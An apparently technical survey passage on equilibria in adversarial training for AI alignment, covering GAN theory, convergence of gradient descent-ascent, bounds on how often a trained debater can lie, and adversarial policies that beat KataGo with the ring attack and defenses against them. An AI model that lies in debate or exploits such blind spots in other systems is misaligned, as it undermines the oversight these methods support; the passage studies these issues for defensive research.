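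The experiment used a smoothed version of this game with three battlefields. Each network had four hidden layers of 16 units and turned 16 random numbers into a division of the army. To measure exploitability, the researchers drew 5,000 divisions from a network and used gradient ascent to find the single division that did best against them. Averaged over 40 runs, the margin by which this division beat the network shrank during training. The networks learned to avoid both splitting the army evenly and putting nearly all of it on one battlefield.

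This test is stricter than the theorem in that it covers opponents of any size, since some single division is always a best response to a fixed mixture. But gradient ascent may miss the best response, in which case the true exploitability is higher than the measured one. The experiment also falls outside the theorem because its generators take 16 random numbers as input, while the theorem covers generators that take only one. Gidel and colleagues think extending the theorem to more inputs is possible but very challenging.

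### Mixing language models

The theorem also requires a bilinear payoff, so it covers the Wasserstein GAN but not the original one. Many games between language models meet this requirement. If two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ answer the same prompt and a fixed judge compares the answers, the average payoff is

$$\sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,\Pr(y \text{ beats } y'),$$

which is linear in each policy's probabilities. A KL penalty makes the payoff nonlinear but keeps it convex-concave, so Sion's theorem still applies even though the limited-capacity theorem doesn't.

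The assumption about generators does not carry over. A language model doesn't turn one random number into a whole response. It is autoregressive: it draws one token, or piece of text, at a time, and each draw depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. There is a more direct way to mix such models, however. Toss a coin before the response begins, and let policy $\pi_1$ write all of it with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ write all of it otherwise. The resulting distribution over responses is the mixture $\lambda\pi_1+(1-\lambda)\pi_2$. By the rule for conditional probability, the chance that the next token is $y_j$, given the earlier tokens $y_{<j}$, is

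$$w_j\,\pi_1(y_j\mid y_{<j}) + (1-w_j)\,\pi_2(y_j\mid y_{<j}),\qquad w_j=\frac{\lambda\,\pi_1(y_{<j})}{\lambda\,\pi_1(y_{<j})+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_2(y_{<j})}.$$

(Every term also depends on the prompt.) This is a next-token distribution, so the mixture is itself an autoregressive policy. The weight $w_j$ is the probability that $\pi_1$ is generating the response, given the text so far. Suppose $\pi_1$ always writes "Yes, always" and $\pi_2$ always writes "No, never". An equal mixture starts with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, but after "Yes" the weight on $\pi_1$ is 1 and the response ends with "always". Averaging the two models' next-token probabilities at every step would instead make half the responses "Yes, never" or "No, always".

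The same argument works for a debate with several turns, provided each debater can see everything it has written so far. The opponent's token probabilities cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of $w_j$.

The set of all autoregressive policies is therefore convex. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length it is also compact, so a game with a bilinear payoff has an equilibrium in which each side uses a single policy. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, a policy has to assign about $10^{470}$ probabilities for each prompt. A network of fixed size can represent only some of these policies, and it may not be able to represent a mixture of two that it can represent, so the set of policies available to it may not be convex.

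A network about twice as large could run both models, keep track of $w_j$ and mix their predictions. The sampling argument of Gidel and colleagues needs only a bounded bilinear payoff that changes smoothly with the opponent's weights, so putting $K$ language models side by side should lead to a similar $\sqrt p$ limit. This estimate is pessimistic for models fine-tuned from the same base, since they share most of their computation and one network might hold many of them with few extra parameters. To preserve the mixture, the developer also has to keep sampling from the model's probabilities, because a deployed model that always picks the most likely token plays a pure strategy.

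Two recent papers prove that an equilibrium exists, but their proofs don't cover the single networks they train. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator to write harmful and harmless texts that a safety classifier mislabels, and trains the classifier on its mistakes. The proof applies von Neumann's theorem to a game in which the players can choose any distributions, whereas the trained classifier is a single network with half a billion parameters. That classifier beat others of similar size by more than 20% on average, which is good evidence that the training data helped but doesn't show whether the classifier is near an equilibrium.

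*DUEL* (2026) pits a challenger against a solver on reasoning about images. It treats the networks' weights as strategies and uses Glicksberg's theorem to show that an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists. It then states that max-min equals min-max when each player uses a single setting of the weights. That doesn't follow, and the game with payoff $(x-y)^2$ is a counterexample.

### GANs with no equilibrium

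Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, show that limiting one player can remove the equilibrium. In one example, the real data follow a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation $\sigma$ greater than 1. The generator can produce a bell curve with any center, but its standard deviation can be at most 1.

Suppose the generator centers its curve at 0. The curve is too narrow, so numbers far from 0 are more likely to be real than generated, and the best discriminator gives them higher scores. The generator can do better by moving its whole curve to one side, where the scores are higher. The discriminator should then change its scores, and so on. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the generator can gain by moving in this way wherever its curve is, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The result holds for the original GAN, the Wasserstein GAN and several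 others.

Mixing restores the equilibrium here. If the generator keeps its standard deviation at 1 but draws its center from a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2-1$, the variances add up to $\sigma^2$ and its output matches the data exactly. The discriminator then cannot improve on giving every number the same score, and the generator cannot improve by changing its output. The example is therefore compatible with the theorem of Gidel and colleagues. Under that theorem a larger network can approximately imitate such mixtures, but this generator is too restricted to do so.

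An equilibrium can exist even when the generator cannot match the data. If the data are narrower than any curve the generator can produce, the best discriminator against a curve centered at 0 gives higher scores to numbers near 0, so the generator gains nothing by moving the curve. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that this is an equilibrium for Wasserstein GANs.

They also trained three standard types of GAN on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces, then froze each discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six cases the generator's objective quickly improved while its images got much worse. The trained pairs were therefore not equilibria, though this doesn't show that those games had none.

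Farnia and Ozdaglar suggest judging GANs by the proximal equilibrium instead, in which the discriminator may adjust to the generator's move but is penalized for changing too much. As *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains, a very large penalty gives the Nash equilibrium, and zero penalty gives a Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator as leader. When Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the test and let the discriminator adjust in this way, most of the generators kept their image quality.

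If training leads to a Stackelberg equilibrium, it matters whether the developer deploys the leader or the follower. The leader's guarantee holds against every opponent in the follower's class, but a follower can do badly once the leader moves, as the frozen discriminators show.

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) had earlier proved that a finite mixture of generators can keep the payoff of any discriminator with $p$ parameters within $\varepsilon$ of what it would get by guessing, provided a single generator can produce any chosen image. The mixture needs on the order of $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ generators, which is more than $100p$ for $\varepsilon=0.1$. A specially designed network with roughly $p^2$ parameters can achieve the same alone, so the protected player, here the generator, is again much larger than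 its opponent.

The experiments used mixtures of only five generators and five discriminators. On CIFAR-10 this raised the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN with five times as many parameters reached 7.34, so the gain did not come from size alone.

A generator that wins this game may not have learned the data. Arora and colleagues show that a discriminator with $p$ parameters can barely distinguish the full range of real images from a fixed list of about $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ of them. A generator that has memorized such a list is at an approximate equilibrium, although it never produces anything new. Likewise, a policy trained against a small critic or attacker could be at equilibrium and still have faults that no model of that size can find.

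## Whether gradient training finds an equilibrium

In gradient descent-ascent, one player in a zero-sum game steps down the gradient of the payoff while the other steps up it. A single network that minimizes a fixed loss makes steady progress if its steps are small enough, but two players may circle an equilibrium, spiral away from it or reach it, depending on the update rule.

### Three update rules for one game

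Matching pennies is enough to show this. Let $x=2p-1$ measure how far Even leans towards heads and $y=2q-1$ how far Odd does, where 0 means a fair coin. Even's average payoff is $xy$, which she tries to maximize and Odd tries to minimize, and the equilibrium is $x=y=0$. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) works through this payoff with $x$ and $y$ allowed to take any real value.

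If both players update at the same moment with step size $\eta$, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_t,$$

and squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

At $\eta=0.1$, every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so the distance is 1.64 times as large after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. The players circle the equilibrium as they move away, and each lap increases the distance by 37% at $\eta=0.1$. At $\eta=0.01$, a lap takes ten times as many steps and increases the distance by 3%.

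*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains the spiral geometrically. The players always move at right angles to the line joining them to the equilibrium. Infinitely small steps would keep them on a circle, but any finite step follows the tangent and lands outside it.

Many training loops update one player first and let the other respond to the new strategy, so that $y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_{t+1}$. By substitution, $x^2+y^2+\eta xy$ stays constant. The players therefore move along a nearly circular ellipse around the equilibrium, neither converging to it nor diverging from it. Bailey and colleagues prove a similar result for larger games, if the steps are small enough.

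In the extragradient method, each player works out where an ordinary step would lead, then steps from the original position using the gradient at that look-ahead point. Even's update becomes $x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta(y_t-\eta x_t)$, and the new term, $-\eta^2x_t$, pulls $x$ towards zero. The squared distance now shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$ per step. Each step needs two gradient computations, although Gidel and colleagues also give a version that reuses the previous look-ahead gradient and needs only one.

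The table gives the distance from equilibrium for all three rules, starting from $x=1$, $y=0$ with $\eta=0.1$.

| Update rule | Last iterate, 100 steps | Last iterate, 1,000 steps | Average iterate, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 145 | 1.44 |
| Alternating | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

### Why the average can converge when the last iterate does not

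Under alternating updates, the last iterate makes no progress toward equilibrium, but the average gets close to it. Each step Even takes is $\eta$ times Odd's current strategy, so her total movement is $\eta$ times the sum of his strategies. She stays on the flattened circle, so that sum is bounded, and Odd's average shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. The same holds for Even's average. The argument fails for simultaneous updates because the players aren't confined to a fixed region.

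A more general argument uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. Suppose the payoff is linear in each player's strategy. Even's payoff from any $x$ against Odd's average strategy $\bar y$ is then the average of her payoffs from $x$ against $y_1,\dots,y_T$. The best such $x$ beats what she actually earned per round by her regret divided by $T$. The same holds for Odd, and what they actually earned cancels out, which leaves

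$$\max_x v(x,\bar y)-\min_y v(\bar x,y)=\frac{R_{\text{Even}}+R_{\text{Odd}}}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is the duality gap of the average strategies. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove this identity for a wider class of games in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*. When payoffs are bounded, standard learning algorithms keep regret to about $\sqrt T$ against any opponent, so the gap falls like $1/\sqrt T$. Alternating play can improve on this rate. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) gives a version with adaptive step sizes that keeps regret bounded, and its output is also an average.

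For neural networks, this average is a mixture of checkpoints saved during training, and a developer has to deploy it as a mixed strategy. A developer who deploys only the final checkpoint gets a single point on the cycle. If Even starts at 70% heads, Odd starts at 50%, and they take turns updating, Even's exploitability swings between 0 and about 0.4 for as long as training continues, so her final exploitability depends on when training stops.

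A penalty can also make the last iterate converge, even with simultaneous updates. If $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}x^2$ is subtracted from Even's payoff and $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}y^2$ from Odd's, simultaneous updates with $\lambda=\eta=0.1$ shrink the distance to the equilibrium exactly as fast as extragradient does. Unlike the KL penalty in most alignment games, this penalty doesn't move the equilibrium, because it happens to be centered there. Cai and colleagues report that a penalty of order $\varepsilon$ gives an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the original game in roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ steps. However, the developer has to match the penalty's strength to the length of training. Some algorithms for preference games work in a similar way.

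These rates assume that a player learns how each of its options would have scored. A language model in reinforcement learning receives only the scores of the responses it sampled, which theorists call bandit feedback. Under bandit feedback, Cai and colleagues improved on earlier results by proving that the last iterate's gap falls like $(d/T)^{1/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of options and $T$ is the number of rounds. This bound is uninformative until there are more rounds than options, and there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) improves the dependence on $T$ to $T^{-1/2}$ for players who also see what their opponent did, as a model in self-play can. Ignoring the dependence on $d$, a gap of 0.01 would then take about ten thousand rounds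 instead of ten billion.

Changing a network's weights affects many responses at once, so the network doesn't learn about each response separately. This makes learning possible with so many options, but it also means these theorems don't apply to the network.

### Cycles and false equilibria in hidden games

Suppose that Even's probability of heads is $f(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all her weights, and Odd's is $g(\phi)$. By the chain rule, gradient ascent moves her weights by

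$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\frac{\partial v}{\partial f}\,\nabla f(\theta).$$

The first factor depends on the game and the opponent, and the second depends only on her own network. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies such games, in which the payoff is bilinear in the outputs but not in the weights. With two options per player, Odd can affect only the speed and direction in which Even's weights move along a fixed curve. A network with a million weights still only moves back and forth along such a curve, so $f$ and $g$ are enough to describe the whole state of training.

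They show that training with very small steps conserves a quantity, much as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy. If both players pass a single weight through a sigmoid, the standard S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, the conserved quantity in matching pennies is

$$\frac{1}{f(1-f)}+\frac{1}{g(1-g)}.$$

Its minimum is 8, which it reaches only at the equilibrium. If Even starts at 70% heads and Odd at 50%, its value stays at about 8.76, so the players never reach the equilibrium. Whenever Even passes through 50%, Odd is at 30% or 70%. However, the time averages of $f$, $g$ and the payoff do converge to their equilibrium values.

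Training can follow more complicated paths in games with more options. For sigmoid players, Flokas and colleagues prove Poincaré recurrence, meaning that training from almost every starting point repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to where it began. When training takes steps of finite length, the otherwise conserved quantity can only grow or stay the same, so training that starts away from the equilibrium cannot converge to it.

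Training can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. If $\nabla f(\theta)=0$, the weights stay where they are whatever the payoff. One example is the two-weight network of the previous section, with output $abx$, at $a=b=0$. Changing either weight alone has no effect on the output there, so the gradient is zero however large the loss is. A small random disturbance would get that network moving again, but Flokas and colleagues construct games where that would not be enough.

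Suppose that, near her current weights, Even's probability of heads peaks at 0.3, and Odd's peaks at 0.8. Even shows mostly tails and Odd shows mostly heads, so each would gain by showing more heads, but both are already at their peaks. If a disturbance moves either of them away, the gradient brings them back, so a developer who looked only at the gradients would think that training had converged. Yet Even loses 0.24 pennies a round, although she would win 0.6 by always showing heads. The duality gap is 1, half the largest possible value in this game.

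The remedy in Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, is to correct for the network's effect on the gradient. With one weight and one output, the correction divides the gradient by $f'(\theta)^2$. The output then moves at a rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt}=f'(\theta)\cdot\frac{1}{f'(\theta)^2}\cdot f'(\theta)\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial f}=\frac{\partial v}{\partial f},$$

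as if Even were adjusting her probability directly. The division is impossible where $f'(\theta)=0$, so Sakos and colleagues assume that this never happens. For larger networks the corresponding condition concerns the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. The Jacobian must have full rank, which means that a player can nudge its outputs in any direction by some small change to its weights.

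Under this assumption, their method converges in games whose payoff is strongly convex-concave, meaning that it curves by at least a fixed amount in each player's outputs. If the payoff is merely convex-concave, as in a bilinear game, the guarantee covers only an average. In a game of rock-paper-scissors between two small networks, the method found the equilibrium, in which each network plays each move one third of the time.

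### How hard the search can be

The failures so far come from particular update rules, and a better rule might avoid them. Whether any algorithm could find an equilibrium quickly in every game is a question for complexity theory. Daskalakis and colleagues study an easier target, the local equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small enough compared with $\varepsilon$, every point qualifies, because a move that short can't change the payoff by more than $\varepsilon$. For larger $\delta$, up to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, not every point qualifies, but a local equilibrium always exists. The proof treats one step of gradient descent-ascent as a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself, which must leave some point unmoved by Brouwer's theorem.

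A local equilibrium guarantees much less than a true one. In the game with payoff $(x-y)^2$, which has no pure equilibrium, $x=y=\tfrac12$ is a local equilibrium for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.07$. Moving $x$ by 0.07 would raise its payoff by only about 0.005, but moving it to either end of its range would raise it by 0.25.

Even this weaker target can be hard to find. The relevant class of problems is PPAD, which is defined by a problem called End-of-the-Line. It involves a graph with $2^n$ nodes, where two short programs compute the nodes immediately before and after any given node. Each node has at most one neighbor in each direction, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, since the path cannot go on forever or run back into itself, but following it could take up to $2^n$ steps. PPAD contains every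 problem that translates efficiently into this one, and a problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it. Finding Nash equilibria in games that are not zero-sum is PPAD-hard too. No fast algorithm is known for PPAD-hard problems, though nobody has proved that none exists.

Minimization is easier because the loss measures progress. As long as the gradient is large, each step lowers the loss by at least a certain amount, and the loss cannot fall forever. Gradient descent therefore finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to $L/\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of dimensions. In a game, one player's improvement raises the payoff and the other's lowers it, so a path of improvements can pass through the same payoffs many times or close into a loop. The payoff therefore doesn't show how far along the path the players are. Daskalakis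 and colleagues use this fact to construct a smooth payoff in which the paths of improvement form a maze.

Their proof needs joint constraints, which limit one player's choices according to the other's, for example by requiring $x$ and $y$ to stay close together. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler proof that works even for payoffs quadratic in $x$ and linear in $y$. But two neural networks don't normally restrict each other's weights, so it was unclear whether these results were relevant to games between networks.

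Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, removed this limitation. They prove that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when each player picks a list of numbers between 0 and 1 independently of the other. Hardness proofs for equilibria usually make one player imitate the other, which is difficult in a zero-sum game because if one player gains by imitating, the other gains by escaping. Their payoff function allows for both outcomes. It combines two PPAD-hard problems, one of which concerns a logic circuit where a large distance between the players' numbers stands for 1 and a small distance for 0. At any local equilibrium, either these distances solve the circuit problem, or the players are close together somewhere they should not be and their position solves the other problem.

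The theorem rules out an algorithm that quickly finds accurate local equilibria in all smooth games, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly. It doesn't show that typical games are hard, since the hard ones are built to encode circuits. In the construction of Bernasconi and Castiglioni, $\varepsilon$ is less than $10^{-42}$ and shrinks further as the circuit grows, so the proof leaves open whether a fast method could reach an error of 0.01. With joint constraints, Bernasconi and colleagues do prove hardness for a fixed error. Because smoothness alone is not enough, a convergence proof for an alignment method has to use some special feature of the game.

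### When training provably converges

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use hidden convexity. Their payoff combines a term that is bilinear in the two players' outputs with a penalty for each player that is strongly convex in that player's own outputs. These penalties play the same role as the penalty in the $xy$ game. Each player is a network with one hidden layer, and the players take turns to update. If the layers are wide enough and the weights start at suitable random values, training converges to a global equilibrium with high probability. The error shrinks exponentially, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes about the same number of steps.

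The proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which for a loss $\ell$ with minimum $\ell^*$ says that

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla \ell(\theta)\|^2\;\ge\;m\,\big(\ell(\theta)-\ell^*\big)$$

for some $m>0$. The gradient can then be zero only where the loss is as low as possible, which rules out false equilibria like the one at 0.3 and 0.8. If the payoff is strongly convex in a player's outputs with constant $\mu$, the condition holds for the weights with $m=\mu\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian. This number measures how strongly the weights can move the outputs in the direction where they have least influence. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the guarantee becomes a hundred times weaker, and at $\sigma=0$ it disappears.

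The proof therefore has to show that $\sigma$ stays away from zero throughout training. In a wide network with random weights, $\sigma$ starts out large enough with high probability. It changes only gradually as the weights move, so it stays large enough within some distance $R$ of the starting point. Within that distance, the updates tend to get shorter each round, and their lengths add up to a finite total. The total depends on how far the players start from equilibrium, measured by how much they could still gain. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that, with enough width, the total is less than $R$, so the weights stay within that distance.

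As they point out, this means the players have to start fairly close to equilibrium. The theorem covers wide networks that need to move only a little, not a long training run that completely changes a model's behavior.

The minimizer takes much smaller steps than the maximizer. If the gradient's rate of change is at most 1 and the constant in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is 0.1, the minimizer's step is 1,800 times smaller. The maximizer, much like the follower in a Stackelberg game, can then stay close to a best response while the minimizer slowly changes.

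For $n$ training examples with $d$ input dimensions, the width has to grow like $n^3/d$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, each player would need a million hidden units for a thousand examples with a thousand dimensions, and $10^{14}$ for a million examples with ten thousand dimensions. Comparable results for minimizing a single loss need only a width proportional to $n$.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also prove convergence for a game in which the players choose the inputs to two networks with fixed random weights. Here the network width has to be only 256 times the larger of the input and output dimensions. This game is closer to the situation of an attacker searching for a harmful input, but a deployed model has trained weights, and its users type discrete tokens.

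Language-model training breaks nearly all the assumptions of the main theorem.

| Assumption | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, fully connected | Many layers, with attention |
| Width grows like $n^3/d$ | Width is at most in the tens of thousands, however much data there is |
| Weights start at random Gaussian values | Fine-tuning starts from a trained model |
| Each player has its own weights | One model may play both sides |
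| Players take turns, with exact gradients and fixed step sizes | Gradients are noisy estimates from sampled responses, step sizes adapt, and one player may take many steps in a row |
| A fixed set of inputs of equal length, varied enough to cover the input space | Prompts are token sequences, and an attacker may keep inventing new ones |
| The payoff is known and never changes | A learned reward model or judge supplies it, and may itself be in training |
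| The payoff is strongly convex-concave in the outputs | It is not, if the outputs are the scores that the model gives to tokens |
| The Jacobian has full rank at the start and stays that way | It cannot, if the outputs are the probabilities of whole responses |
| The game has an equilibrium in the networks' weights | Networks of limited size may have none |

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis see the architecture as the main gap between their theorem and practice, and the alternating updates as the most harmless assumption. They also say their random starting weights are close to common practice. That is fair for networks trained from scratch, but alignment usually starts from a trained model, and the proof relies on randomness to make $\sigma$ large.

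For language models, the assumptions about convexity and rank look harder to repair than the one about architecture. A language model's final layer gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With two options, softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. A sigmoid is neither convex nor concave, so a payoff that is linear in the probabilities is not convex-concave in the scores. Treating the probabilities of whole responses as the outputs restores the convexity, and a KL penalty can strengthen it to strong convexity. But a model with a trillion weights cannot adjust $10^{470}$ probabilities independently. Small changes to the weights can never move the probabilities in every direction, so $\sigma$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, however wide the layers are.

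## Near-equilibrium play and how exploitable trained players are

Training that never reaches an equilibrium may still end near one, with a small duality gap. How much honesty or safety a small gap guarantees depends on how much payoff the player loses from each failure. The developer also has to know how small the gap is, which is hard to establish in large games.

### From a small gap to a rare failure

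Suppose Even finishes training with strategy $\bar x$ and Odd with $\bar y$. Their duality gap splits into two parts:

$$\max_x v(x,\bar y)-\min_y v(\bar x,y)=\big[\max_x v(x,\bar y)-v(\bar x,\bar y)\big]+\big[v(\bar x,\bar y)-\min_y v(\bar x,y)\big].$$

The first bracket is what Even could gain by switching to a best response, and the second is what Odd could gain. Neither can be negative, so if the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, each player is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response to the other.

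Now let one player be a debater that answers randomly chosen questions. Suppose that on every question a dishonest answer earns at least $\delta$ less than the best response would. An honest answer earns at most as much as the best response. If the debater is dishonest on a share $s$ of the questions, its average payoff therefore falls short of the best response by at least $s\delta$. Since the shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$,

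$$s\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.25$, the debater is dishonest on at most 4% of questions. This is the best bound these assumptions allow, because a debater that loses 0.25 on 4% of questions and plays perfectly on the rest loses 0.01 on average.

The bound weakens as $\delta$ shrinks. It allows lies on 20% of questions at $\delta=0.05$ and on all questions at $\delta=0.01$. Values this small are realistic. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a lie that lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 49% reduces the expected payoff by only 0.01. Training may also leave mostly lies of this kind, since lies that reduce the payoff more produce a stronger gradient and tend to disappear sooner.

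How much a lie lowers a debater's payoff also depends on the opponent. If the training opponent cannot expose a certain lie, the lie may not lower the payoff at all, and the bound is then useless however close the debater is to a best response. A bound based on exploitability does not depend on the training opponent. Suppose that whenever a debater lies on a share $s$ of questions, some opponent can hold its average payoff to at least $s\delta$ below the value of the game. A debater with exploitability $\varepsilon$ then lies on at most a share $\varepsilon/\delta$ of the questions. But to measure exploitability, the developer has to find the opponent that would lower the debater's payoff the most.

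Very rare failures barely change an average payoff. If a model fails on one prompt in a million and each failure lowers the payoff by a full point, its average falls by 0.000001. With a standard deviation of half a point in payoffs, a developer needs 250 billion test prompts to reduce the sampling error to that size. If the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, as it did for the average strategies in the previous section, getting it below one in a million takes about a trillion rounds of training. Counting failures directly is easier if someone can recognize them, but it still takes about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At this failure rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day would fail about a thousand times a day.

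If the opponent chooses the prompt, one who knows the bad prompt can send it every time, so the failure lowers the model's score by a full point instead of a millionth of a point. A small gap in that game would rule out the failure, but a developer can only confirm that the gap is small by searching for such prompts.

### Why a trained opponent gives only a lower bound

Computing an exact best response usually requires going through the whole game. *Approximate exploitability* describes this as barely feasible for a form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and out of reach for Go, which has about $10^{170}$. It instead proposes freezing the player and training an opponent against it with reinforcement learning. As in the Colonel Blotto experiment, the measured damage is only a lower bound on exploitability, because the trained opponent may not find the best response.

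The paper checks the method where the exact answer is known. In Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, trained opponents found 93% of the duality gap of an agent that had learned by ordinary self-play. Against a player that always calls in Texas hold'em, they found only 69%. In chess, an opponent learned to beat an early checkpoint of a program modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for board games, but not checkpoints with at least twice as much training. The paper attributes this to the opponent never winning a game, which left it with nothing to learn from. Such a failed attack is weak evidence that the player is safe.

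Match results can be even less informative. The self-play agent in Leduc poker had a duality gap of 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player that acts at random. A nearly unexploitable opponent beat the agent but won only 30% of what a best response would have won, so the result understated the agent's weakness, as in matching pennies.

Exploitability can also be too harsh a measure. A strong chess program that always loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move. For games like chess and Go, it therefore makes sense to measure how much computation an attacker needs to find a winning strategy.

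### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by self-play. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and its developers measure this search in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries started from random weights, faced progressively stronger versions of KataGo, and learned only from their own moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

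The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 72% when it used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

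If the players draw lots for color, Go is a symmetric game with value zero. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo's losing 97% of games to an adversary means its exploitability is at least 0.94, out of a possible 1. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have weaknesses, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go. It was surprising that finding this one took so little computation, about 14% of what was used to train KataGo.

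The adversary loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness before.

### Three defenses

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to make such a program harder to attack. The table gives results for the adversaries they trained against the defended programs. The last column compares the total computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the total used to train the defended program.

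| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary wins | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more attack positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| The same | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
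| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the ring attack by starting a small share of self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then retrained that adversary, using 8% of the computation used to train the defense, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variant of the same attack. Another adversary learned a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a board position.

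In each of nine rounds, the defender trained on a mixture of self-play and games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved defender. With at least 16 visits per move, each defender usually beat every earlier adversary. But a new adversary that had played none of the intermediate defenders won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, using under 5% of the defender's computation.

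KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. One theory was that this made large rings hard to recognize. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but also lost to the ring attack. The computation in the table looks high because this program took little computation to train and because the figure includes training the original adversary, from which the new one started. Retraining the adversary used less computation than training the program.

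The defenses did help. When Wu added positions from two of the newer attacks to KataGo's training, the win rates of those adversaries fell from 91% to 0% and from 65% to 3%. At 4,096 visits, the strongest adversary that Tseng and colleagues report won 75% of games against the May 2024 program and 59% against the nine-round defender, compared with 97% against the original KataGo. Search also protected better against some attacks, as the fall from 81% to 4% shows. But the nine-round defender's robustness came with weaker ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

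None of the defended programs avoided these blunders as well as an amateur does. A person who sees the ring attack coming can capture the stones inside the ring first.

### What self-play leaves out

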